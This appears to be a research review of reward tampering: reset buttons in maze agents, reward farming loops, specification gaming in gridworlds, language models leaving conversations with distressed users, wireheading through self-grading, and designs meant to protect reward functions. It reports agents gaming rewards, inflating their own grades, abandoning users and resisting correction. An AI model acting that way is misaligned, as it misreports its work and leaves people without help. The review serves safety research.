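Resetting again doesn't raise the agent's total reward. Suppose an agent resets at once and earns 0.75. Its needs then grow until the drive is 0.03, which lowers its total by 0.03. A second reset earns the 0.03 back, so the total is still 0.75.

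An agent that never finishes the maze therefore earns at most 0.75, while one that finishes it can earn much more. The shortest solution in a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps. With γ at 0.99, the reward for reaching the goal that quickly is worth about 0.83 at the start of the episode, already above the 0.75 cap. The agent also relieves its needs on the way by picking up the key and opening the door.

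Metoyer checked this by finding the shortest solution to 200 layouts of each maze and adding up the rewards along it. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, walking straight to the goal earned at least 1.419 on every DoorKey layout. An agent with a reset could earn slightly more, at least 1.481, by pressing it on the first step and sometimes again just before the goal.

The best of the routes with a reset used it once on 143 layouts and twice on the other 57. When needs grew four times as fast, the best of these routes used it twice on all 200. An early reset helps because discounting makes immediate relief worth more than later relief, and a late one removes whatever has grown back. But each reset takes a step, which delays reaching the goal. In a simplified maze where the best policy could be calculated exactly, having a reset added only 0.012 to the total at the slower growth rate and 0.048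 at the faster one.

### What the agents learned

So a perfect optimizer would press once or twice and finish the maze. PPO almost never learned to do this. The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the maze in each setting. "Normalization" rescales PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected, so that they have the same average and spread in every batch of experience.

| Maze | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
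|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. The difference was just as clear in KeyCorridor, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a ball.

With normalization on, agents with a reset also did worse than agents with no needs. PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with only the reward for finishing, in 20 of 20 with needs added, and in 1 of 20 with both needs and the reset. With normalization off, PPO never solved the maze from the finishing reward alone, so those runs can't show whether a resettable signal is worse than none.

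The agents are more accurately described as failing to learn the maze than as learning to tamper. Their behavior stayed close to random, and their episodes usually ran almost to the time limit. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. Depending on the setting, they pressed the reset button on 6 to 27 percent of steps, compared with about 14 percent for a random agent.

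The agents' needs still stayed low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they collected 93 to 96 percent of the cap. But their total reward was less than half what the best route would have earned.

### Why they didn't learn the maze

A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which probably keeps its needs low before it has learned anything. This removes much of the needs' guidance toward the goal. Without a reset, the agent can relieve its need to grasp only by picking something up, and its need to open only by moving a door, and both are steps toward the goal. Once the reset has brought the needs close to 0, picking up the key brings almost no reward.

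But without this guidance, the agents should still have done about as well as those with no needs, which solved 11 of 20 runs. Metoyer suggests they did worse because the frequent small rewards from resetting obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. Normalization could contribute, because it measures each result against the others in the same batch. No experiment has tested this explanation.

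The training records fit it, however. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended up failing, only 7 had begun to learn the maze before their success declined. The other 70 seem to have reached the goal by luck and never learned to do it again.

A care robot that could turn down its distress during training might have the same problem. If it usually did so before a nurse arrived, it would get little relief from the patient's recovery and might never learn that fetching a nurse helps.

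A different learner might do better, since nearly all these runs used the same PPO settings. One setting gives a small bonus for unpredictable behavior, which could matter for agents that never became predictable. But adjusting this bonus did not fix a similar failure in language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models on text versions of small grid games and found that they settled on strategies that earned some reward before they discovered safer ones. The comparison is imperfect because in one of those games the unsafe strategy earned more.

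### Charging for the reset

A moderate penalty for using the reset was enough to solve the problem. Metoyer subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each press and trained 20 agents at each penalty level, using DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalization on.

| Price per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent resetting | Average success rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 4% |
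| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 82% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | None | 90% |

When the reset carried no penalty, agents typically pressed it about 39 times per episode. At that rate, a penalty of 0.01 per press would total 0.39, about half the maximum reward they can earn from relief. A penalty of 0.1 per press would total 3.9, more than five times that maximum.

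With a penalty of 0.1 for resetting, seven of the 20 agents still reset their needs at least once per episode on average, yet all seven solved the maze. Agents learned more slowly with this penalty than when they had no way to reset.

This result was surprising because Metoyer had predicted that PPO would keep pressing the reset at a penalty of 0.1 and solve only about 3 of 20 runs, even though the best policy in the simplified maze stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Training starts to succeed at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but no run tested a value in between.

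Distressed observers in the escape experiments also helped more when leaving was harder. For the care robot, though, a small penalty might not be enough. Finishing the maze was already the best policy without a penalty, so the penalty only had to help PPO learn it. In the worked example, a robot rewarded only for its own relief would still leave if using the open door carried a penalty of 0.1.

### Farming

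Some agents without a reset failed in another way. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved their need to grasp. Metoyer calls this farming, which means repeating a cycle of events in the world that earns a reward each time. Farming doesn't interfere with the reward's input, since picking up an object is supposed to relieve the need.

Farming became more common as needs grew faster. With normalization on, no DoorKey agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

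Farming was a bad strategy even for relieving needs. The agents kept their need to grasp fairly low, but their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20 per step, the farmers lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode from their rising drive. One extra pick-up could be worthwhile at that rate, and the best routes to the goal included one on 199 of 200 layouts, but on those routes the agent then finished the maze.

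Early in training, Metoyer started 20 agents in the same room as the goal to test whether agents farmed because they got stuck in the cycle before ever finding the goal. Ten of them still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 that had started normally.

Farming also depended on details of the task and the learner. It disappeared in DoorKey when normalization was off. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all stopped by the end. It is hard to say from only two mazes how common the problem would be elsewhere.

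When there is no cap, farming can yield a large reward. In another test, agents received a fixed bonus for every event, however often they repeated it. All 20 agents farmed, with about 297 pick-ups per episode and a total bonus of about 77.

Language models can fall into similar loops without being trained on the task. In one of the text games that Çağatan and Zhao used, a boat earns points by crossing arrow tiles around a track. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, collecting points from the same arrow, and averaged 9 points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24. Nobody had told either model the rules, so GPT-5-mini may have failed to work out that laps were worth more.

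A care robot could collect reward by adjusting a patient's pillow every few minutes while his broken leg went untreated. If its reward also depended on the leg, this would be a poor strategy, but the robot might still learn it.

### How far the maze results apply to vicarious distress

The agents in the mazes didn't learn an available solution that they should have preferred. Proving that helping is the best policy under some reward therefore doesn't show that training will produce an agent that helps. Analyses of an agent's incentive to tamper have the same limit, because they describe what an ideal optimizer would do. A learner can miss a harmful shortcut that the reward favors, as earlier algorithms did in NetHack.

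The mazes test only part of the problem of vicarious distress, because they contain no one else who could suffer. The agent's needs also grow on their own, whereas a robot's vicarious distress would rise and fall with what it perceived of the patient. Finishing the maze has its own reward, so the agents had more reason to do the task than a robot rewarded only for relieving its own distress would have to help. Without that reward, an agent could get all the available relief by pressing the button immediately, and would have no reason to walk to the goal unless its needs grew back.

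The cap is a mathematical result that holds for any policy. The claim that finishing the maze earns more than the cap has weaker support, because Metoyer checked it only after the experiments, on a sample of layouts. The check also assumes that the agent knows the whole maze, although the trained agents saw only part of it at a time.

Metoyer says the predictions were written down before each round of the main experiments, but readers can't verify this. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, including the prediction that farming would appear in both mazes and the one about a price of 0.1. Metoyer correctly predicted that a free reset would stop agents from solving each maze. The program that detected pick-ups and door openings missed some events.

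A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), addressed both problems by publishing the plan in advance and correcting the program. This time a computer searched for the needs instead of a person designing them. It trained agents with 240 candidate rewards on two mazes, neither of which had a reset, and looked for the rewards that helped agents learn most.

With the chosen reward, agents in DoorKey averaged an 83 percent success rate during training. When Metoyer trained new agents with the same reward and a free reset, the average fell to 14 percent, which was lower than with no added needs. Testing the reward in mazes without this shortcut had not revealed the problem. Similarly, a designer might choose the distress signal that produced the most helping in a locked room, then find that the robot stopped helping once it could leave.

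### Other shortcuts

Metoyer's agents changed their own internal state, but an agent can also earn an undeserved reward by changing what a sensor detects. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor counted the squares that didn't look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor counted the square either way.

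The trained robot covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin. It scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, while a robot that did nothing would have scored 20. Osei then penalized the robot for covering dirt or ending the episode with dirt it hadn't delivered, and added examples of proper cleaning to its training. The new robot also scored 23, but it delivered two of the four patches and covered none. The comparison involves only two trained robots on a single layout, and the penalty worked against tricks the designer already knew about.

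Covering the dirt resembles silencing the patient with a pillow.

The noisy TV is an older example of a reward that an agent can produce for itself. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for encountering things they couldn't predict, which helped them explore a nine-room maze and find a goal. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents could now earn the reward by changing the channel, and they learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

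With enough training, some of these agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Metoyer's agents might also have recovered if training had lasted longer than 2 million steps. But longer training doesn't reliably solve the problem, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes it as open. The paper proposes rewarding an agent for getting better at prediction instead of for being surprised. Random channels then stop producing reward, because the agent can't learn to predict them.

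Some shortcuts also make the task harder later. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) added a "drug" to the game Snake. In the game, a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. The drug was worth more points than a seed but made the snake grow much faster, which made a collision more likely. Agents trained with the drug scored lower than agents for which it was worth no points.

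This is weak evidence of addiction, because the agents ate only slightly more drugs than seeds and the difference wasn't significant. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition under which addiction should appear. On their grid, a drug would have to be worth more than 55 times as much as a seed, but the drugs they tested were worth only 1.5 and 6 times as much.

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got a clearer result with a square that gave agents a small bonus for as long as they stayed on it. When the bonus exceeded a certain size, agents stopped pursuing their goal and spent most of their time on the square. When Prasad removed the bonus and continued training, they left the square and stopped going back.

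Agents that had learned to avoid something were harder to change. In another of Prasad's experiments, agents received a penalty whenever a danger was in view. They could reach a valuable goal through a corridor lined with lava or a less valuable one by a safe route. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73 percent of the time, and those with the largest penalty never did. After Prasad removed the penalty and trained those agents further, they chose it only 20 percent of the time. The safe route still led to a reward, so they had little chance to learn that the corridor no longer carried a penalty.

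The agents recovered when Prasad temporarily penalized the safe route instead. They then chose the valuable goal 93 percent of the time, even after that penalty ended. A care robot that learned to stay away from suffering patients might likewise keep avoiding them after its designer corrected the reward, unless something made it go back into their rooms.

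## How language models respond to distress, exits and control of their own score

As far as outsiders know, no developer has trained the language models described here on a self-relief reward, so their behavior shows how they act in similar situations, not what such training would do. A model that consoles someone or drops a painful subject may be copying the human-written text it first learned to predict, or repeating answers its developer later rewarded, without having learned to lower any distress signal.

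### Replying to a struggling agent

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how models treat one another. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had about 12 minutes left to finish a programming task that needed nearly all of that time. A message then arrived from another agent working on a difficult mathematical proof, and Claude could either reply or continue its own work. The researchers wrote five versions of the message and collected 150 decisions on each.

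| Distress expressed | What the other agent reported | Claude replied |
|---|---|---|
| None | Steady progress | 2 of 150 (1.3%) |
| Mild | Slower than hoped, but it saw a way forward | 0 of 150 (0%) |
| Moderate | The proof wasn't clicking, and it was regrouping | 1 of 150 (0.7%) |
| High | Stuck for hours, frustrated and doubtful of finishing | 142 of 150 (94.7%) |
| Extreme | Completely stuck, exhausted and demoralized | 150 of 150 (100%) |

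Claude replied much more often to the high-distress message than to the moderate one, although another AI model gave both the same distress score, 2 out of 3. The high-distress message was also the first in which the agent said it was stuck and might not finish. Claude may therefore have been responding to the need for help rather than to the distress. Testing a calm message from an agent that was just as stuck would help to separate these two explanations.

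Claude's replies resemble those of the concerned observers who helped Elaine although they could leave. But Claude could easily ignore the other agent in every version of the test, so the test can't show whether an easy exit affected its choice.

Claude did much less for the other agent in a more natural version of the situation. It worked on its own task while the other agent struggled with the proof and posted about it on a shared forum. Claude could learn that the other agent existed only by reading the forum. It comforted or praised the other agent in 15 percent of sessions and offered to help in 3 percent. In about two thirds of sessions, it never addressed the other agent. The first test, by contrast, put the distress directly in front of Claude and asked for a decision, as a tester might place the care robot in the patient's room.

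Claude also helped less often when helping meant leaving more of its other work undone. In another test, it monitored conversations in which one agent insulted another, and stepping in meant leaving other conversations unreviewed. In the three conversations where the number left unreviewed made a difference, Claude always stepped in when that number was at most one, about half the time when it was 30, and 18 percent of the time when it was 200. Stepping in less often isn't necessarily selfish, because the unreviewed conversations might also have included someone who needed help.

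### Comfort and practical help

Cassel and colleagues also had five models act as manager to a second agent, the worker, which had to fix a software bug. An automated reviewer made reasonable requests about the code but added contemptuous remarks about the worker. The researchers had told the worker that the way it was treated affected it and that it should let its manager know. The manager could console the worker privately or file a public report about the reviewer's conduct.

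Managers comforted the worker in 33 percent of 500 episodes but reported the reviewer's conduct in 4.4 percent. No model reported the reviewer in more than 10 percent of its episodes. The managers seem to have been able to file reports, since they filed one of some kind in 21.8 percent of episodes, mostly about the code. Every episode in which a manager reported the reviewer still ended with the bug fix accepted.

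The table compares the comfort each model gave its worker with its behavior toward the struggling agent on the forum. Each percentage comes from 100 episodes.

| Model | Comforted its worker | Comforted or praised the agent on the forum | Offered that agent help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 15% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 22% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 5% | 3% |
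| Grok 4.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Only Gemini offered the agent on the forum help more often than comfort. Grok's scores were zero because it got stuck posting the same idle status message, so they don't show that it declined to help. In a different test, where helping meant giving up places in a queue for computing time, Grok helped most often and GPT-5.5 came second. A model that rarely consoles others may still give up something for them, so comfort is a poor measure of how much a model helps.

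### When comfort silences the source

The managers' kind messages helped if the worker needed encouragement, but not if it needed the insults to stop. In 91 percent of the episodes with comfort, the manager also told the worker to ignore the insults, which Cassel and colleagues think could reflect either care or a wish to keep the worker on task.

However, the low rate of conduct reports isn't strong evidence of silencing. The managers knew that no human was available to take over during the episode, so a report probably wouldn't have stopped the remarks in time to help that worker. It would mainly have helped later workers.

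The reviewer used the same script for every worker, but managers comforted Gemini workers in 55 percent of episodes and Kimi workers in 15 percent. This may be because some workers reported more distress than others, and managers responded more to those reports than to the insults. If so, a worker that stayed quiet would get less comfort for the same treatment.

Displaying distress too often can also backfire. In 80 of the forum sessions, Grok was the struggling agent and a different model could respond. Grok posted 6,730 messages and received support in only one session. In another, Gemini described the repeated updates as disruptive and decided to report them to Grok's operator. Stopping the messages would have made the forum quieter but left the proof unfinished. Gemini may not have recognized the updates as signs of distress, in which case it was reinterpreting Grok's situation as well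 as trying to silence Grok.

Claude's judgment of who matters also affected what it did. When it designed experiments on other models, it expressed more concern for larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between a model's size and Claude's concern. It dismissed lying to a very small model as not "a meaningful ethical issue". Greater concern for larger models could be reasonable if they are more likely to be capable of suffering. But in a test about sharing a budget, Claude's choices varied with the other agent's label, which didn't change what that agent needed. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51 percent of sessions when the researchers labeled GPT-5.5 as Claude, and to another copy of Claude in only 15 percent when they labeled that copy as GPT-5.5.

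These results come from researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship program, who include Anthropic's own model in the comparison. They call the behavior "apparent" regard for welfare and accept that some of it might come from a general aversion to text that resembles distress. If so, a model could act on that aversion just by making the text stop, even if no one was better off.

### Leaving the conversation

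When Claude designed experiments that put another model in an impossible situation, it gave that model a way to leave in 29 percent of them, although nobody had asked for one. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied what models do when they have such an exit themselves.

A model could choose to leave by calling a software tool, writing a particular phrase, or answering a question about whether it wanted to leave, which the researchers inserted after each of its replies. Leaving always meant switching to a new conversation, with the old one cleared from the model's input. This would have been a more complete escape than Elaine's observers had, because the model would have kept no record of the user's distress. But the researchers also told the models that their choice wouldn't affect the current conversation.

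Ensign and colleagues had three models continue real conversations that people had had with earlier chatbots. The models chose to leave between 0.28 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the set of conversations. The researchers found two reasons to think these rates were too high. Models left up to four times as often when another model had written the earlier replies. And when one model was asked directly about leaving, about 22 percent of its apparent exits were mistakes. For instance, a model that had been translating text for the user might try to translate the question. Correcting for both problems lowered the estimated range to between 0.06 and 7 percent.

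The top of the corrected range is still more than a hundred times the bottom. Models also left different conversations under the three methods, so it is hard to say that a model has a stable preference for avoiding any particular subject.

The researchers examined 8,319 conversations that the model Qwen2.5-7B had left, to find out why. The situations they listed included abusive users, harmful requests, disgusting topics, role-playing, and users correcting the model's mistakes. In some cases Qwen left after a user had rightly corrected it, and its stated reason was that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information.

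The models left some distressed users. Ensign and colleagues report that mental health concerns, writing in capital letters and a discussion of writer's block could prompt a model to leave. Qwen's stated reason was difficulty handling such an emotional topic. Their list also classifies a question about how to self-harm as a harmful request, though the person asking might be in crisis.

Qwen's explanation sounds like personal distress but is weak evidence of it, because Qwen learned from text in which people often say a subject is too much for them. The question about leaving also mentioned feeling upset or uncomfortable, which suggested a reason to give. The effect on the user would be the same whatever caused the model to leave. The researchers count such exits as behavior that developers shouldn't reinforce.

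They also built a set of 1,630 test messages covering many of these situations. The typical OpenAI model left in response to 1.7 percent of them, the typical Anthropic model 2.2 percent, and the typical open-weight model 3.9 percent. Most of the messages were harmful requests and none came from a long conversation, so these figures don't measure how often a model would leave someone who gradually became more upset.

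Making a model less likely to refuse requests sometimes made it more likely to leave the conversation. Without jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, two small models left without refusing in response to at most 2 percent of the test messages. With some jailbreaks, this rose as high as 34 percent. But a jailbreak changes much else about a model's behavior, so the increase may not mean that leaving replaced refusing.

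### Anthropic's rule about users in crisis

Anthropic has given some of its models a real way to leave conversations. Ensign and colleagues describe a tool that, as of July 2025, let Claude Opus 4 permanently end a conversation. Anthropic introduced it in case the model had welfare that abuse could harm. The instructions allowed the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation and an explicit warning. They prohibited it if the user might be at risk of suicide or self-harm, be in a mental health crisis, or harm someone else.

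The prohibition bars the model from leaving the kind of conversation where leaving could do the most damage and where a model with vicarious distress would have the strongest reason to leave.

It isn't clear whether the same rule is still in force. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for successive models. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed it to use a tool to end a conversation, after one warning, if the user mistreated it. The prompt for Fable 5.1 didn't mention the tool. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it said its rules for ending conversations were in a separate set of instructions, which Anthropic hadn't published. It described the tool as a last resort against persistent abuse. The answer he quotes doesn't mention users in crisis, and a model's account of its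 own instructions can be wrong.

According to the November 9 version in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), Claude should express concern to a person who may be in crisis and offer suitable resources. If someone in distress asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude should withhold it and address the distress. These instructions don't mention the tool for ending conversations.

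A model that is forbidden to end a conversation can still fail to help. It could answer every message with the same helpline number, which might be what one user needs but a way to avoid engaging with another. Anthropic also advises Claude to avoid listening in a way that amplifies negative feelings. This could keep a user from sinking deeper into despair, but a model that followed the advice badly might steer the user away from the subject altogether.

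### Models that grade themselves

A model can also avoid bad news by changing how it scores a situation. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive and summarize news articles.

Each model was trained under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of its work set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own work, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade of its own work was the reward. Comparing the last two conditions shows how much of any grade inflation came from the reward rather than from ordinary overconfidence.

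Africa and Ting first proved that giving the top grade is the best policy if it always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most some smaller amount, *q*. An agent that gives itself the top grade at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step and then gives itself top grades earns at most *q* + γ/(1 − γ). An agent that gives itself top grades from the start earns at least 1 − *q* more, and this difference is always positive. The proof assumes that the top grade is always available and has no later consequences. Unlike the reset button in Metoyer's mazes, which could earn no more than the relief available, the top grade gives the full reward every time.

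The models learned to inflate the grades they gave themselves within 500 rounds of training. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it graded itself, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. The average grade for summaries exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of the gap was present without any incentive to inflate.

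Part of that gap may come from the accuracy measure, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary can score low. This doesn't explain why accuracy was lower when the model graded itself, but the training method may. It reinforced the answer and the grade together, so a poor summary followed by a high grade also became more likely.

Self-grading didn't always ruin the work. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, than for summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades sooner when a task is ambiguous, because honest work is then less certain to be rewarded.

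If that is right, letting an agent grade vicarious distress would be risky. It is often harder to tell how much someone is suffering than whether a film review is positive. A care robot rewarded for reporting low patient distress could learn to report that every patient was comfortable. It wouldn't have to discover a door or a dial, because reporting on patients would already be part of its job. But the experiment tested only two small models on a task that didn't involve suffering, and a larger model might behave differently.

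### Tampering in small grid worlds

Language models can also score well by changing what they see. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced simple games that give an agent one score and keep a second, hidden score for how well it does what the designer intended. Çağatan and Zhao adapted these games for language models. In one, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The visible score counts all the plants that look watered, and the hidden score counts only the plants that have actually been watered.

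| Model | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The gap between the scores suggests that three of the models used the bucket at least sometimes. It doesn't show that they meant to deceive anyone, because the prompt didn't explain the rules or mention that the plants needed water. Their visible scores were also far below the maximum, so they didn't fully exploit the trick. A care robot might likewise wander out of range of a patient's moans before it had learned that this relieved its distress.

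Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on two other games in which the visible and hidden scores can diverge, though not on the tomato game. Before training, these models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap. In the boat race, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters then learned the same back-and-forth loop that GPT-5-mini had used. Their visible score rose to about 22 while their hidden score ended near 0, compared with a maximum of about 50 for completing laps. In the other game, prompts that encouraged exploration led the models to try more routes at first, but the models still settled on an unsafe shortcut.

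In another game, the agent should not avoid a square where the game may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it misidentified the square as an object to collect and moved straight onto it. Helping behavior in a test could also come from this kind of error.

### Emotion inside the model

All these experiments observe a model's behavior. Other researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to emotions. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes an attempt to find the components that produce these patterns. The researchers gave a model text without emotion words and guided it to express different emotions, so that differences in its internal activity would reflect the emotion rather than the wording.

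Such patterns may affect more than a model's tone. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found that emotion representations can influence misaligned behavior such as reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing what its designer intended. A distress-like state could therefore make a model more or less likely to take a shortcut. But the model would learn to take shortcuts to end the distress only if a fall in that state earned it a reward.

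## Reward designs that keep the agent helping

The care robot leaves through the open door because its reward depends on its own distress signal, so the most direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the patient's condition. This is easier in simulation, where the program has direct access to the partner's state. On a real ward, the reward would have to rely on an estimate. That estimate could be wrong or out of date, and the robot might be able to influence it.

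### Remembering the patient

One design rewards the robot for lowering its estimate of the patient's distress, and maintains that estimate when the patient is out of sight. At each step, the robot predicts the patient's distress from what it last observed and from how such pain usually develops. It then corrects the prediction using new evidence, such as a moan, a monitor reading or a report from the nurse. Rolling into the corridor provides no new evidence about the patient, so it doesn't lower the estimate or earn a reward.

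In the worked example, this raises the penalty for leaving through the open door to 5.5, the same as for the other-state agent, so the robot would help. If someone else helped first and told the robot, the robot's distress would end without it having to return to the room.

The belief can also cover patients the robot hasn't seen yet, which weakens the motive to stay out of their rooms. Suppose that one patient in ten behind a closed door is in pain. A self-relief robot receives no penalty until it looks, so its best policy is never to look. A robot with accurate beliefs expects an average penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if it passes by. If it looks and helps whenever it finds someone in pain, its average penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 plus the effort of looking, so it should look whenever looking takes less than 0.2 units of effort.

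The calculation works because looking doesn't change an accurate belief on average. The one-in-ten chance of bad news balances the nine-in-ten chance of mildly good news. But the reward formula can upset this balance. Suppose a hidden patient's distress is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the drive is the square of the distress. If the program squares the average estimate, the drive is 1 before the robot looks. Afterward it is 0 or 4, which averages 2, so the robot has a reason not to look. Averaging the squares instead fixes this, because the result is 2 both before and after looking.

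Yoshida and Man squared a single estimate in their five-position world. Squaring one estimate shouldn't have mattered there, because the partner's expression was always visible, but it could matter for a robot that can choose whether to look at its partner.

Support for this design is mostly theoretical. The design resembles Byrnes's explanation of why people still fear a spider after closing their eyes, but no experiment seems to have given a learning agent such a belief about a partner and then let it leave. The robot could also still turn down the weight on the patient's distress, or come to believe that the patient is fine.

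### Protecting the reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward. They draw causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how the agent's actions affect other things and how those things affect the reward. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from its actions to the reward.

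The care robot's actions can affect its reward by changing the patient's condition, the settings of the reward function (such as the weight on the patient's distress), or the sensor readings that the function receives. The designer wants the robot to influence its reward only through the patient's condition.

Current-reward-function optimization removes the path through the settings. Let R(s; θ) be the reward for state *s* when the reward function has settings θ. At step *k*, an ordinary agent plans to maximize

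R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

so it can gain by changing the later settings. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimization judges the whole future by the settings it has now:

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

In the worked example, turning down the weight was the robot's best choice when the door was locked. Under the new rule, the robot would score the ten steps of distress using its current weight of 0.5. Turning down the weight would then carry a penalty of 1 + 5 = 6, twice the penalty for helping, so the robot would fetch the nurse.

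The robot's settings may also change later for other reasons, and it will then act on the new ones. Suppose the designer plans to lower the weight slightly because the robot calls nurses too often. A robot that takes this into account can foresee that it will help less by its present standards, so it may try to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if it would always act on its current settings. This version has no reason to resist the designer's correction or to change the settings itself, but it also has no reason to protect them, so it would take a shortcut that happened to turn the weight down.

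These conclusions assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If nurses checked the robots' settings and sent those with a low weight to the laundry, a robot that preferred the laundry could gain by lowering its own weight.

### False inputs

Current-reward-function optimization doesn't stop the robot from covering its camera. Covering the camera leaves the reward function's settings unchanged but turns its input black. A black image shows nobody suffering, so the robot's current reward function gives a very high score to a future full of black images.

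One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues discuss is a history-based reward. It depends on everything the robot has seen and done, so it can be withheld when the image goes black just after the robot reaches for its camera lens. They show that a suitable reward of this kind exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because the robot could be rewarded for acting that way. But a designer who already knew how the robot should act could program that behavior directly.

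The other remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its latest observation. A robot that knows it has covered the camera can still predict that the patient is in pain. Because the belief persists, the same design can also deal with a robot that leaves the patient and goes into the corridor.

This works only if the robot's model of the world represents the patient's condition and the reward function interprets that representation correctly. Training a model to predict observations favors tracking the patient's condition only if some later observation might depend on it. The robot must also have no incentive to change the model, so the model needs the same kind of protection as the settings.

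A simpler partial safeguard is to have the robot detect distress with the same camera it uses to find its way around, so that covering the camera would also make it harder for the robot to navigate. A separate sensor used only to detect distress would remove that drawback and make tampering more attractive.

### Tests of protected rewards

Everitt and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns a related idea into a working algorithm. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both resulting policies by what the agent currently values. The agent learns from the experience only if doing so would not lower the score.

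One test used a small game in which an agent earns points for moving diamonds to a goal area and loses points for moving rocks there. A switch makes the reward function give ten points for rocks. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the switch, while protected agents kept collecting diamonds. Across four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, protected agents did about as well as agents trained on the reward the designer intended.

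The tomato game, in which a bucket makes every plant look watered, was harder. The method worked there only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked which plants were really wet. This supports Everitt and colleagues' point that protecting what an agent values isn't enough when its inputs are false. The hardest part is still unsolved for the care robot, which would have to learn an accurate model of the patient for itself.

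The agents also needed some early experience without a chance to cheat. In one game, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for all ten runs, while agents without this training cheated like ordinary agents. A designer could start the care robot in a locked room. But if the robot learned there to value silence instead of the patient's recovery, leaving would pass the check. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a boat-racing agent that has already learned to value the boosts along the track.

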